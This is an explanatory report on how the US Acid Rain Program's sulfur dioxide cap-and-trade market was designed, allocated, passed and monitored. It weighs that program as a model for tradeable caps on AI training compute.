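# The US Acid Rain Program as a model for tradeable limits on AI training compute

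## What are cap-and-trade, training compute and a compute quota?

The Acid Rain Program is a US federal program that limits the sulfur dioxide power plants may release. Congress created it in Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. The law set a national total for these emissions, divided it into one-ton allowances, and let plant owners buy, sell and save them. Nearly every plant complied, at a lower cost than most forecasts. The program became the standard example of cap-and-trade, a rule that fixes the total amount of an activity, divides it into allowances and lets holders trade them.

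Some researchers now propose a similar cap on the computation that companies use to train the largest AI models, and would let those companies trade shares of the cap. No government has adopted such a scheme, so the sulfur dioxide market is one of the few sources of evidence on how it might work.

### Sulfur dioxide in 1990

Burning coal turns most of its sulfur into sulfur dioxide. The gas reacts in the air to form sulfuric acid and fine sulfate particles. The acid falls in rain, snow and dry dust, and can kill fish in poorly buffered lakes, weaken forests and erode limestone. People downwind breathe the particles. In 1990, power plants, most of them coal-fired, produced roughly two-thirds of US sulfur dioxide emissions.

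The Clean Air Act of 1970 had made part of the problem worse. It limited the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the air, which regulators measured near the ground. A plant owner could meet the limits by building a taller smokestack, which lowered the concentration around the plant without reducing emissions. The wind then carried the gas hundreds of miles. Plants in the Ohio Valley and the Midwest met their local limits while acid fell on the Adirondacks, New England and eastern Canada. Congress restricted the practice in 1977, but many tall stacks had already been built.

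What mattered to a lake in the Adirondacks was the total tonnage going up across a whole region, and no rule limited that total.

### Prescriptive rules, taxes and caps

Under prescriptive regulation, the government specifies what equipment each polluter must install, or how much it may emit per unit of fuel or output. The United States had tried both forms. A 1971 federal standard limited new coal plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in their fuel. A 1979 revision required new plants to remove a set percentage of the gas, which in practice usually meant installing a scrubber, a device that washes exhaust with lime or limestone. Compliance with such rules is fairly easy to check, and they guarantee some control at every plant they cover. However, they do not limit total emissions, which double if plants burn twice as much coal at the same rate.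 Because the strict standards applied to new plants, owners also had a reason to keep old, dirty ones running.

Under an emissions tax, polluters pay for every ton they emit. Plants that can cut emissions for less than the tax will do so, and the rest will pay. The government knows the price in advance but has to guess how much plants will emit. A cap fixes total emissions, and the price depends on how hard the cuts turn out to be.

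Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons a year and the government wants to cut their total by 6,000 tons. Plant A can cut up to 6,000 tons by switching to low-sulfur coal, at $100 a ton. Plant B can cut as much, but at $500 a ton. These figures are the plants' abatement costs, the cost of avoiding one more ton. A rule that makes each plant cut 3,000 tons costs $1.8 million. Under a cap of 14,000 tons, with 7,000 allowances for each plant, A can cut 6,000 tons and sell its 3,000 spare allowances to B for between $100 and $500 each. Emissions fall by the same amount, but the cuts cost $600,000. Economists call the $1.2 million saving the gains from trade.

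A tax of $300 a ton would produce the same cuts. But a tax of $90 would produce none, and a tax of $600 would produce twice as many as the government wanted. To set the tax correctly, officials need to know the plants' costs, which the owners know better and have little reason to reveal. With a cap, officials can get the tonnage right without knowing the costs, but the allowance price could be much higher or lower than anyone expected.

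A fixed quantity is safer than a tax if damage climbs steeply once an activity passes some level, but a tax is safer if damage rises gently and costs might shoot up. People who fear that AI could become catastrophic beyond a certain scale therefore have a reason to consider caps first.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the Acid Rain Program, says in *Market-based Mechanisms* that the cap is meant to sustain its protection "regardless of growth in the sector". Owners could choose to install new controls, make better use of old ones, switch fuels, buy allowances, or use allowances saved from earlier years, a practice known as banking.

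### Training compute, FLOP and inference

Developers train a modern AI model by running enormous amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers a little at a time. Training consists almost entirely of simple arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model.

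A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is separate from the total amount of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. A regulator can use speed to estimate how quickly a developer could reach a given total, but the legal measure is the total.

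The Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers bought from 2022 onward, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, and a data center with 100,000 chips would need about twelve days. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10^25, a ten-thousandfold increase. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030.

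Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but a popular model gives a great many. According to the journal article, their combined compute can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude. A limit on training compute does not cover inference. The distinction between training and other work is also less clear than the definition suggests. Most published estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

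### Why governments use compute as a handle

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day. Governments worry about what these models can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Belfield concedes that regulating those abilities directly would make more sense, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. They can, however, estimate compute before training starts.

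Compute is also somewhat related to ability. Researchers have found that models make fewer errors as compute, data and network size increase, following regular mathematical relationships called scaling laws. Practical skills improve less smoothly. The journal article gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early and smaller versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored, since all-or-nothing marking can hide gradual improvement. Either way, a regulator can use FLOP to judge roughly how strong a model is, but can tell much less about which dangerous things it can do.

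Large-scale compute is also more practical to regulate because it is hard to hide. It requires expensive chips, big buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield estimated that international regulation could focus on five to ten companies, and noted that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, the nuclear goods that governments already control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He also acknowledged that large improvements in algorithms, or ways to spread training across many smaller sites, would undo the argument.

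### The thresholds in law

By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had written training-compute thresholds, measured in FLOP, into their laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP for the EU and 10^26 for each of the states.

| Law | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties |
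|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties began in August 2025 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish safety framework and transparency reports, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Enacted December 2025, since amended | Similar to California's |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

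National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) gives the start date for California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois. New York at first covered a model only if its compute had also cost more than $100 million, or if a developer had derived it from a model that met both the compute and cost tests. The legislature later dropped the cost test and the rule on derived models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). All three states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

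There is no federal compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. A later Trump order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models, but according to Crowell & Moring it left the definition of those models to the director of the National Security Agency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has meanwhile opposed the states' efforts to regulate AI. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November 2026 midterm elections could bring a federal standard, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

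These thresholds do not limit training compute. Under the Illinois law, a developer that passes 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report before it releases the model. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. A developer that meets these requirements may go on to train models at 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will have passed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and nothing in the three state laws would slow that growth.

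The journal article recommends that governments use a compute threshold only as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise measure of risk. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer spends some time and money on reports, whereas a cap may prevent the model from being built at all. Evidence that compute is a good enough measure for a filter therefore does not establish that it is good enough for a cap.

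### Does any government cap training compute?

As of early December 2026, no known law anywhere limits the total compute that developers may use for training. California has come closest. On November 18, the state released recommendations that propose, but do not create, a power to cap "recursive self-improvement". *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) defines this as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

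On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services set compute limits for large frontier developers. Those developers would have to publish monthly accounts of how they divide their compute, and independent evaluators would check them. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the limit would apply to the share of a company's compute that goes to self-improving AI, and that the office would review it every quarter. The legislature has not yet considered the bill, and neither source mentions trading.

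A cap on a share of compute is also weaker than a cap on the total amount. If the limit were 20 percent and a company doubled its data centers, it could double the compute it used for self-improvement and stay within the law. The old limits on pounds of sulfur dioxide per unit of heat had the same weakness.

### Compute quotas and permits

A compute quota is a limit on the training compute that a licensed developer may use in a given period. Unlike a threshold, a quota requires a developer that reaches it to stop. It also differs from a ceiling on the size of a single training run, which would let a company carry out any number of runs just below the ceiling.

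A quota becomes tradeable when a developer may sell the part it does not use. The proposals generally call what is sold a compute permit, which is a right to use a stated amount of compute or, in some versions, to build it. Suppose a government allowed 10^28 FLOP of frontier training in a year and gave each of five developers a permit for 2×10^27. A developer that needed only half of its permit could sell 10^27 FLOP to a rival, who could then train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP, 50% more than its own quota allowed. The national total would stay the same, but the largest model might well get larger. This has no close parallel in the sulfur dioxide market, and it may matter a good deal if the danger lies in the most capable single model.

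### Five conditions

Whether the Acid Rain Program is a good model for compute depends on how far AI training meets five conditions.

1. Few sources. A regulator can keep an account for every large power plant but not for every car. A market needs enough participants to trade with one another, however, so the number can also be too small.
2. Precise measurement. An allowance for one ton is worth buying only if someone reliably counts the tons.
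3. Penalties that deter. Breaking the rule has to cost more than obeying it, and polluters have to expect that they will actually pay.
4. Gains from trade. If every participant faces the same cost of cutting back, trading saves nothing, and a plain quota would do as well.
5. A capped quantity that tracks the harm. Each ton of sulfur dioxide adds to the acid that falls downwind, although where the plant stands affects whose lake suffers. With AI the harm would come from what a model can do and how people use it, and a count of FLOP is at best an indirect measure of either.

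## How did the sulfur dioxide market work?

Congress wrote most of the market's design into the 1990 law: the total number of allowances, the formula for dividing them, the trading rules and, for the first phase, the number for each boiler. EPA issued the allowances, kept the accounts and checked allowances against emissions.

### The goal and the two phases

Title IV aimed to reduce annual sulfur dioxide emissions permanently to 10 million tons below the 1980 level, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*. Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*, put total US emissions in 1980 at about 25.9 million tons, including about 17.5 million from power plants. The market covered power plants almost exclusively, and its eventual cap of 8.95 million tons was about half of their 1980 emissions. The cap therefore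 accounted for roughly 8.5 million tons of the goal, and the rest had to come from other sources.

Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) write in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of different emissions targets. Instead of weighing costs against benefits, policymakers looked for the "elbow" of the cost curve, the point beyond which each further ton becomes much more expensive to avoid. They also wanted a cut big enough to win over environmental groups and honor a campaign pledge by President George H. W. Bush.

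Phase I ran from 1995 through 1999 and covered 263 of the dirtiest units (single boilers or turbines) at 110 plants, almost all east of the Mississippi. Congress listed the units by name. According to Joskow and Schmalensee's *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, the criteria were a capacity of at least 100 megawatts and emissions of more than 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (mmBtu) of heat in the fuel. Phase II began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly every sizeable fossil-fueled power plant in the 48 contiguous states.

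Because the program covered some plants before others, a company with both kinds could run its Phase I units less and its other units more, which would move emissions outside the market without reducing them. The law did not let owners meet their Phase I obligations this way, but the rule had to be enforced. The Environmental Law Institute's *Implementing an Emissions Cap and Allowance Trading System for Greenhouse Gases* (1997) concluded that bringing in plants of the same kind at different times had caused significant problems.

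### How many allowances each unit received

Apart from a small share that EPA auctioned, owners received their allowances free. The basic formula was:

allowances per year = baseline (mmBtu) × emission rate (pounds per mmBtu) ÷ 2,000

The baseline is the average heat content of the fuel the unit burned each year from 1985 through 1987. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. The emission rate was 2.5 pounds in Phase I. For Phase II, the U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements* set it at 1.2 pounds for most large units that had been emitting more. Cleaner coal units generally got allowances based on their own lower rate, plus 20 percent.

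Unit 3 of the Paradise plant in Kentucky is a good example. The eCFR's *Initial allocations for phase I and phase II*, part of the federal regulations, gives it 57,613 allowances a year for Phase I, plus 1,557 that EPA held back for auction. Together they come to 59,170, which implies a baseline of about 47.3 million mmBtu:

47,336,000 × 2.5 ÷ 2,000 = 59,170

If the unit got the same amount of heat from high-sulfur coal, at 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu, it would emit about 118,000 tons. Its owner would have to cut those emissions in half or buy about 59,000 more allowances. At the Phase II rate of 1.2 pounds, the unit would get only 28,402 allowances for the same baseline, before any bonuses or reductions.

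A plant gets no extra allowances for burning more coal, because the formula uses a fixed baseline from past years. The old limits capped emissions per unit of heat, so a plant that burned more coal could emit more.

Under the U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, owners also kept a unit's allowances after shutting it down. They could sell the allowances or use them to run a newer plant, so they had less reason to keep an old one going. Units that opened after the law passed generally received no allowances, except for some already planned or under construction, so owners of the rest had to get allowances from others. A compute cap built on this formula would give free quotas to today's largest developers and make newcomers pay for theirs.

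### A trade between two plants

Suppose two plants each emit 30,000 tons a year but hold only 20,000 allowances, so both are 10,000 short. One can cut its emissions for $100 a ton, perhaps because low-sulfur coal is cheap to deliver there. The other would have to spend $400 a ton.

If each plant cuts its emissions by 10,000 tons, the low-cost plant spends $1 million and the high-cost plant $4 million, for a total of $5 million. If the low-cost plant makes the whole 20,000-ton cut, the total is $2 million. The low-cost plant then emits 10,000 tons but holds 20,000 allowances, so it can sell the other 10,000.

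At $250 per allowance, the high-cost plant pays the low-cost plant $2.5 million, instead of the $4 million it would have spent without the trade. The low-cost plant has spent $2 million on cuts, so it gains $500,000, whereas without the trade it would have lost $1 million. Each plant is $1.5 million better off, and together they still emit 40,000 tons. How they split the $3 million saving depends on the price.

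A transfer took effect once EPA had received and recorded a certification signed by both parties, and EPA did not have to judge whether the trade was wise. Joskow and Schmalensee compare allowances, which existed only as entries in EPA's computer system, to deposits in a checking account. Anyone could open an account. Brokers bought allowances hoping the price would rise, and environmentalists bought some to keep plants from using them.

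A company that owned several units could also save money without trading with anyone else, by making its cuts wherever they were cheapest and moving allowances between its own accounts. Joskow and Schmalensee think this freedom alone was a major change from earlier regulation.

A plant had to meet local air quality rules no matter how many allowances its owner bought. Under the U.S. Code, an allowance is also not a property right but a "limited authorization" that the government may restrict or end.

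### Banking

Owners could bank an allowance for any later year, but nobody could use one before the year it was issued for. Owners who could reduce emissions cheaply could therefore reduce them more than the law required in Phase I and save the surplus allowances for Phase II, when allowances would be scarcer.

In 1995, according to the Environmental Law Institute, EPA issued 8.7 million allowances and the covered units emitted 5.3 million tons, which left 3.4 million allowances saved for later years. Only 5.7 million of the allowances issued came from the basic Phase I allocation. Most of the others went to units that had joined early and to owners who were installing scrubbers.

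Because of banking, the cap limited total emissions over many years but not emissions in any one year. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power plants emitted 10.2 million tons in 2004 and did not fall to 8.95 million until 2007. This was legal because the owners were using allowances they had saved. It mattered little for acid rain, because a ton does roughly the same damage in one year as in another. But if a compute cap allowed banking, a developer could save three years of quota and use it on one training run three times as large as one year's quota would allow.

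### The auction

In 1990, some people worried that established utilities would refuse to sell their free allowances at any price. Independent power producers and fast-growing utilities were especially concerned because they would need to buy allowances. Congress therefore told EPA to hold back 2.8 percent of the allowances and auction them every year, starting in 1993.

Under the U.S. Code, anyone may submit a sealed bid for a number of allowances at a stated price. EPA fills the highest bid first and works down until the allowances run out, and it may not set a minimum price. The money goes to the owners of the units that gave up the allowances, so the government earns nothing. Some allowances can be used right away, and others only starting seven years later, which lets a company planning a new plant buy ahead.

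The 2014 auction is an example, although the market price had collapsed by then. EPA's *2014 SO2 Allowance Auction* records that nine bidders sought about 630,000 allowances usable that year, while EPA had 125,000 to sell. Seven bidders won allowances, at prices from $0.35 to $5.00 each.

Congress added a second safeguard for newcomers, a reserve of allowances for sale at $1,500 each, with priority for independent power producers. Market prices were far lower, and the reserve had ended by the late 1990s. The auction continued, and EPA's *How to Bid FAQ* (2026) gives March 31 as the scheduled date for that year's results.

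### Opting in

Factories and other sources of sulfur dioxide could choose to join the market. An owner who opted in received free allowances based on the source's past fuel use and 1985 emission rate, and could sell any allowances saved by cutting emissions.

Owners who already planned to emit less might be the most eager to join. A factory about to close could opt in, collect allowances for emissions it was never going to produce, and sell them to a power plant, which would raise total emissions. To prevent this, the U.S. Code bars opt-in sources from selling or banking allowances they gained by shutting down or running less, unless another unit in the program took over their work. Rules like this take effort to apply, and the Environmental Law Institute found that opting in had high administrative costs, which it thought might make the option less useful.

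### The yearly cycle

Each allowance is marked with the first year in which an owner may use it, and EPA issues allowances decades ahead. EPA's 2026 calendar set a July 1 deadline for recording the allowances for 2056. An owner planning a scrubber or a new plant can therefore see how many allowances it will have over most of the equipment's life, unless the government changes the rules.

The accounts for any one year close early in the next. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet* gives the main dates:

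1. On December 31 the compliance year ends.
2. By January 30 owners send in their emissions reports for the last quarter, based on readings from monitors in the smokestacks.
3. By March 1 they must have enough allowances in their accounts. The two months after the year ends give an owner who has run short time to buy more.
4. EPA then deducts one allowance for every ton emitted. Whatever is left stays in the account for later years.

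An owner who comes up short owes a fixed penalty for each missing ton and must also make up the tons later.

### How the bill passed

The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act Amendments by 89 to 11 in April 1990, and the House passed its own by 401 to 21 in May. The bill also dealt with smog, car exhaust and toxic chemicals. Neither chamber voted on the acid rain title separately, so these margins do not show that trading itself was popular.

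Acid rain bills made no progress for most of the 1980s. Joskow and Schmalensee describe three main obstacles. Robert Byrd, who led the Senate Democrats, represented West Virginia, a state that mined high-sulfur coal. John Dingell of Michigan ran the House committee responsible for the bills and feared that any clean air bill would tighten the rules for cars. President Reagan opposed new environmental regulation. Cleanup costs would also have fallen on a few Midwestern states, and proposals to spread them through a national electricity tax angered the West and the Northeast.

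By 1989 much of this had changed. Bush had promised to be an environmental president and to look to markets for solutions. George Mitchell of Maine, who strongly supported acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd as Senate majority leader. The number of miners in the East was falling, from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had circulated a plan for emissions trading, and the administration built on it. Schmalensee himself helped prepare the administration's proposal.

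The negotiators had free allowances to hand out, which people expected to be worth about $5 billion a year once the program was fully running. Auctioning the whole supply would have raised that money for the government, but Schmalensee and Stavins point out that utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought it. Because state regulators then set electricity prices according to utilities' costs, legislators also assumed that the value of free allowances would reach customers rather than just add to profits.

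The final law contained about 30 provisions for dividing the Phase II allowances. Some of them described a single beneficiary in general language:

- One provision covered small, old units of utilities with fewer than 78,000 customers and a fossil-fuel capacity between 250 and 450 megawatts. It applied to two units, both belonging to the city of Springfield, Missouri.
- Another covered large plants burning lignite, a soft brown coal, in states that met all federal air standards. The five units that qualified were in North Dakota, the home state of the chairman of the Senate environment committee.
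- A third covered states whose population had grown by more than 25 percent and that had a very large generating capacity. Only Florida qualified, for up to 40,000 extra allowances a year.

Ten states with many dirty plants also shared 50,000 extra allowances a year, and a group of clean states could claim 125,000. Joskow and Schmalensee describe both provisions as efforts to "buy off" well-organized groups.

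Coal miners did worse, and the Senate rejected by one vote Senator Byrd's proposal for generous aid to those who would lose their jobs. But states that produced high-sulfur coal won 3.5 million Phase I allowances for utilities that installed scrubbers, which let plants keep burning local coal.

Joskow and Schmalensee compared the actual division of allowances with several simpler formulas and found that the dirtiest states did relatively poorly in Phase II, while large states with close elections tended to do well. The allowances therefore did not simply go to whoever had the most to lose. They also simulated votes in both chambers of Congress and concluded that the actual division would have beaten the plausible alternatives. The special provisions moved fairly few allowances. The states' Phase II totals had a correlation of 0.989 with those under a simple rule based on past fuel use and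 emission rates.

### Why the division could be political

Favoring one plant mostly meant fewer allowances for other plants, rather than more pollution as in most environmental laws, because negotiators had agreed early to a provision called the ratchet. EPA would add up all the allowances promised under the special rules and, if the total exceeded the limit, reduce every unit's basic allocation by the same percentage. The basic allocations came to 9.876 million allowances a year against a limit of 8.90 million, so EPA cut each by about 10 percent, while most of those involved had expected less than 5 percent. The ratchet would reduce Paradise 3's allocation from 28,402 allowances to about 25,600.

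Trading also kept an uneven division of the allowances from making the cuts more expensive. The table shows three ways to divide the same 40,000 allowances between the two plants, at a price of $250 per allowance.

| Allowances given to low-cost plant | Allowances given to high-cost plant | Low-cost plant's gain or loss | High-cost plant's gain or loss | Cost of the cuts | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
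| 20,000 | 20,000 | +$0.5 million | −$2.5 million | $2 million | 40,000 tons |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | +$3 million | −$5 million | $2 million | 40,000 tons |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | −$2 million | $0 | $2 million | 40,000 tons |

However the allowances are divided, the low-cost plant makes all the cuts, because it can make them for less than the price of an allowance. The division determines only who pays. This requires trading to be cheap and easy. If owners struggle to find partners, or regulators discourage them from trading, a bad division can leave some plants making expensive cuts, though total emissions stay the same.

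Some allowances were exempt from the ratchet. Late in the negotiations, Congress gave power plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio an extra 200,000 allowances a year for the five years of Phase I, which permitted another million tons of sulfur dioxide in total. The 50,000 a year for the ten dirty states in Phase II were also exempt, which is why the cap is 8.95 million tons rather than 8.90 million. By Joskow and Schmalensee's count, further bonuses raised the yearly supply to about 9.4 million allowances until 2009, so the full cap did not apply until 2010.

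## How were power plant emissions measured?

To deduct an allowance for every ton emitted, EPA needed a count of the tons. Congress required plant owners to measure their emissions, and EPA published the rules for doing so in January 1993. These rules are known as Part 75, after their place in the federal regulations. Owners must report emissions for every hour a unit burns fuel, including during startup, shutdown and malfunctions. Coal-fired units use continuous emissions monitoring, in which instruments in the smokestack measure the gas as it leaves.

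EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions & Answers* gives two reasons for this effort: to make sure the promised cuts happen, and to give allowances a consistent value. If an owner could report 8,000 tons for a plant that emitted 10,000, it would in effect create 2,000 allowances for itself. Total emissions would exceed the cap, and everyone else's allowances would be worth a little less.

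### What the stack monitors record

Power plants measure their sulfur dioxide emissions mainly with two instruments. One measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the stack gas, in parts per million (ppm), and the other measures how much gas flows up the stack, in cubic feet per hour. Many concentration monitors draw a sample of gas through a tube to an analyzer in a climate-controlled shelter, while some shine a beam of light across the stack. Each instrument must take a reading at least once every 15 minutes, and a computer averages the readings for each hour.

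The computer then multiplies concentration by flow. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) gives the formula:

pounds of sulfur dioxide per hour = 1.660 × 10^-7 × concentration (ppm) × flow (cubic feet per hour)

The constant is the weight of sulfur dioxide in a cubic foot of stack gas at a concentration of one part per million. A cubic foot of pure sulfur dioxide weighs about 0.166 pounds under standard conditions, so the constant is a millionth of that.

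Suppose the stack gas contains 400 ppm of sulfur dioxide and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour. The stack then emits 24,000 cubic feet of sulfur dioxide an hour, which weighs 3,984 pounds, or about 2 tons. A unit that ran like this all year would emit about 17,450 tons and need one allowance for each ton. If the unit burned fuel for only half of an hour, the computer would halve that hour's emissions figure.

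The formula multiplies flow by concentration, so if either monitor reads 5 percent low, calculated emissions will also be 5 percent low. Flow monitors count the water vapor in the gas, but some analyzers dry their sample first, which raises the measured concentration. The computer has to correct for this to avoid overstating emissions.

### Testing the instruments

A monitor has to pass certification tests before its owner can use it. EPA then has 120 days to reject the owner's application, and if the agency does nothing, a monitor that passed its tests counts as certified. An owner who misses the testing deadline must report very high values, usually the most the unit could emit, until the monitor passes.

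After that, the owner tests the analyzer every day with gas of known concentration. *Appendix B to Part 75* (2023), a copy of the federal text from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, limits the error to 5 percent of the monitor's "span", which is roughly the highest concentration it should ever have to measure. With a span of 1,000 ppm, the analyzer can be off by 50 ppm and still pass, which is an error of 12.5 percent if the true concentration is 400 ppm. A pass makes the readings valid for the next 26 hours, which is a day plus two hours' grace. If the monitor fails, the owner may not report its readings until it passes again.

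In a stricter test every quarter, the analyzer measures gas at three known concentrations and must come within 5 percent of each. To check the flow monitor each quarter, the computer compares the flow with the electricity the unit generated, since a unit should send about the same amount of gas up the stack whenever it generates the same amount of electricity. At larger units, the ratio of flow to electricity may differ from its value during the last full accuracy test by an average of at most 10 or 15 percent, depending on how the owner calculates it.

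Part 75 also requires a relative accuracy test audit, which can catch errors that calibration gas misses, such as a probe placed where the gas is cleaner than elsewhere in the stack. A specialist testing body measures the stack gas with EPA's reference method while the plant's monitor is running, and compares the two sets of results. The score is the average difference plus a statistical margin for scatter, expressed as a percentage of the average reference reading. The monitor passes at 10 percent or less. At 7.5 percent or less, the owner has to repeat the test only once a year instead of twice, so owners can save money by keeping their monitors more accurate than required. Stacks with very little sulfur dioxide have an alternative limit in ppm, because even a tiny error there would be a large percentage of the reading.

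A monitor can pass this test and still read consistently low. If the results show this, the owner must multiply all later readings by a correction factor. For example, if the monitor averages 400 ppm when the reference method averages 420, the factor is 1.05. The owner of a monitor that reads high can't adjust its readings down, and must either fix it or give up allowances for tons the plant never emitted. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to overstate emissions than to understate them, which protects the cap.

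The owner knows when the accuracy test will happen and can tune the monitor beforehand. The daily and quarterly tests limit how far the monitor can drift afterward, but the plant's own staff can run those.

### Reports and public data

Four times a year, the owner sends EPA an electronic report with the emissions for every hour, the unit's operating data and the test results. The owner must first check the report for errors with EPA's software. Each unit also has a designated representative, a named person responsible for the accuracy of the figures.

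EPA staff can then question the numbers a plant reports. Under the desk audit procedure in EPA (2023), they email the plant, invite the state's monitoring specialist to take part and send follow-up questions. EPA's *Part 75 Policy and Technical Resources* also lists a statistical method for spotting leaks in monitoring systems. These leaks let in outside air, which dilutes the sample, so the plant reports lower emissions than it produced.

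EPA publishes the data for individual plants, so outsiders can check them too, though this has recently become harder. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, writes that the agency used to update a spreadsheet of each plant's emissions about every three months, but has stopped without explaining why. His news organization got the 2025 figures from EPA's database with help from a former agency employee.

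### Fuel records and the cost of monitoring

Owners of units that burn oil or gas may measure how much fuel goes in and have samples analyzed for sulfur, instead of installing a sulfur dioxide monitor in the stack. The fuel meter must be accurate to within 2 percent of its full range. Owners can use the gas company's billing meter if they have no business ties to the company.

The calculation is even simpler for ordinary pipeline gas, because owners can assume 0.0006 pounds of sulfur dioxide per mmBtu of heat. The Phase I allowance formula used 2.5 pounds, more than 4,000 times as much. If Unit 3 at Paradise had gotten its usual 47.3 million mmBtu a year from pipeline gas, it would have emitted about 14 tons, compared with its basic Phase I allocation of 59,170. Even a large error in such a small figure would hardly matter to the cap. Owners of some oil and gas units with very low emissions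 don't need a fuel meter and instead estimate emissions from operating records and standard rates.

Coal-fired units need both a concentration monitor and a flow monitor because fuel records alone would not show how much sulfur dioxide left the stack. The sulfur content of coal varies between deliveries, and a scrubber may remove most of the sulfur dioxide after the coal has burned. For hours when a unit burns only a very low-sulfur fuel, the owner can use a standard rate instead.

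Power plant owners buy the instruments, shelter and software, and then keep paying for calibration gas, maintenance, accuracy tests and the staff who prepare the reports. Most of these costs do not depend on how much a unit emits, so monitoring costs far more per ton at a clean gas-fired unit than at a dirty coal-fired one. EPA reduced the expense by allowing fuel records at units where full monitoring would have added little accuracy. Owners can also petition for exceptions to particular requirements. When EPA approves many similar petitions, it often takes this as a sign that the rule needs changing.

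### Substitute data

Monitors break down, need maintenance and fail their tests. Owners must still report a value for every hour, because otherwise a broken monitor would save them allowances. They can use readings from an approved backup monitor or from EPA's reference method. If they have neither, the computer fills the gap with substitute data, a value set by formula that gets higher as the monitor becomes less reliable.

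The eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* defines availability, the measure of reliability, as the percentage of a unit's last 8,760 operating hours (a full year of nonstop running) for which the owner has valid data. Hours covered by a backup monitor count as valid. A unit can lack valid data for 438 of those hours and still have 95 percent availability.

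The eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets four tiers for sulfur dioxide concentration:

- **95 percent or more:** For an outage of up to 24 hours, the owner reports the average of the last hour before it and the first hour after it. For a longer outage, the owner reports either that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 hours of valid readings, whichever is higher.
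- **At least 90 but below 95 percent:** The same method applies, but the owner can use the simple average only for outages of up to 8 hours, and the 95th percentile replaces the 90th.
- **At least 80 but below 90 percent:** The owner reports the highest reading from the last 720 valid hours, however short the outage.
- **Below 80 percent:** The owner reports the maximum potential concentration.

The 95th percentile is the level that only 5 percent of readings exceed, and 720 hours is 30 days of continuous operation. The maximum potential concentration usually doesn't depend on how the unit has been running. According to J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), owners can calculate it from the highest sulfur content and lowest heat content in at least a year of samples of their highest-sulfur fuel.

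Suppose a monitor with 92 percent availability fails for 30 hours. The readings on either side of the gap average 400 ppm, and the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours is 600 ppm. Because the outage lasted longer than 8 hours, the owner must report the higher number, 600 ppm, for all 30 hours. At a flow of 60 million cubic feet an hour, this raises the reported emissions from 3,984 to 5,976 pounds an hour, which adds about 30 tons over the outage.

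The table shows the same outage at different levels of availability, using an assumed 90th percentile of 550 ppm, highest recent reading of 700 ppm and maximum potential concentration of 1,000 ppm.

| Availability | Concentration reported | Extra tons, compared with 400 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | 550 ppm | 22 |
| 92 percent | 600 ppm | 30 |
| 85 percent | 700 ppm | 45 |
| 75 percent | 1,000 ppm | 90 |

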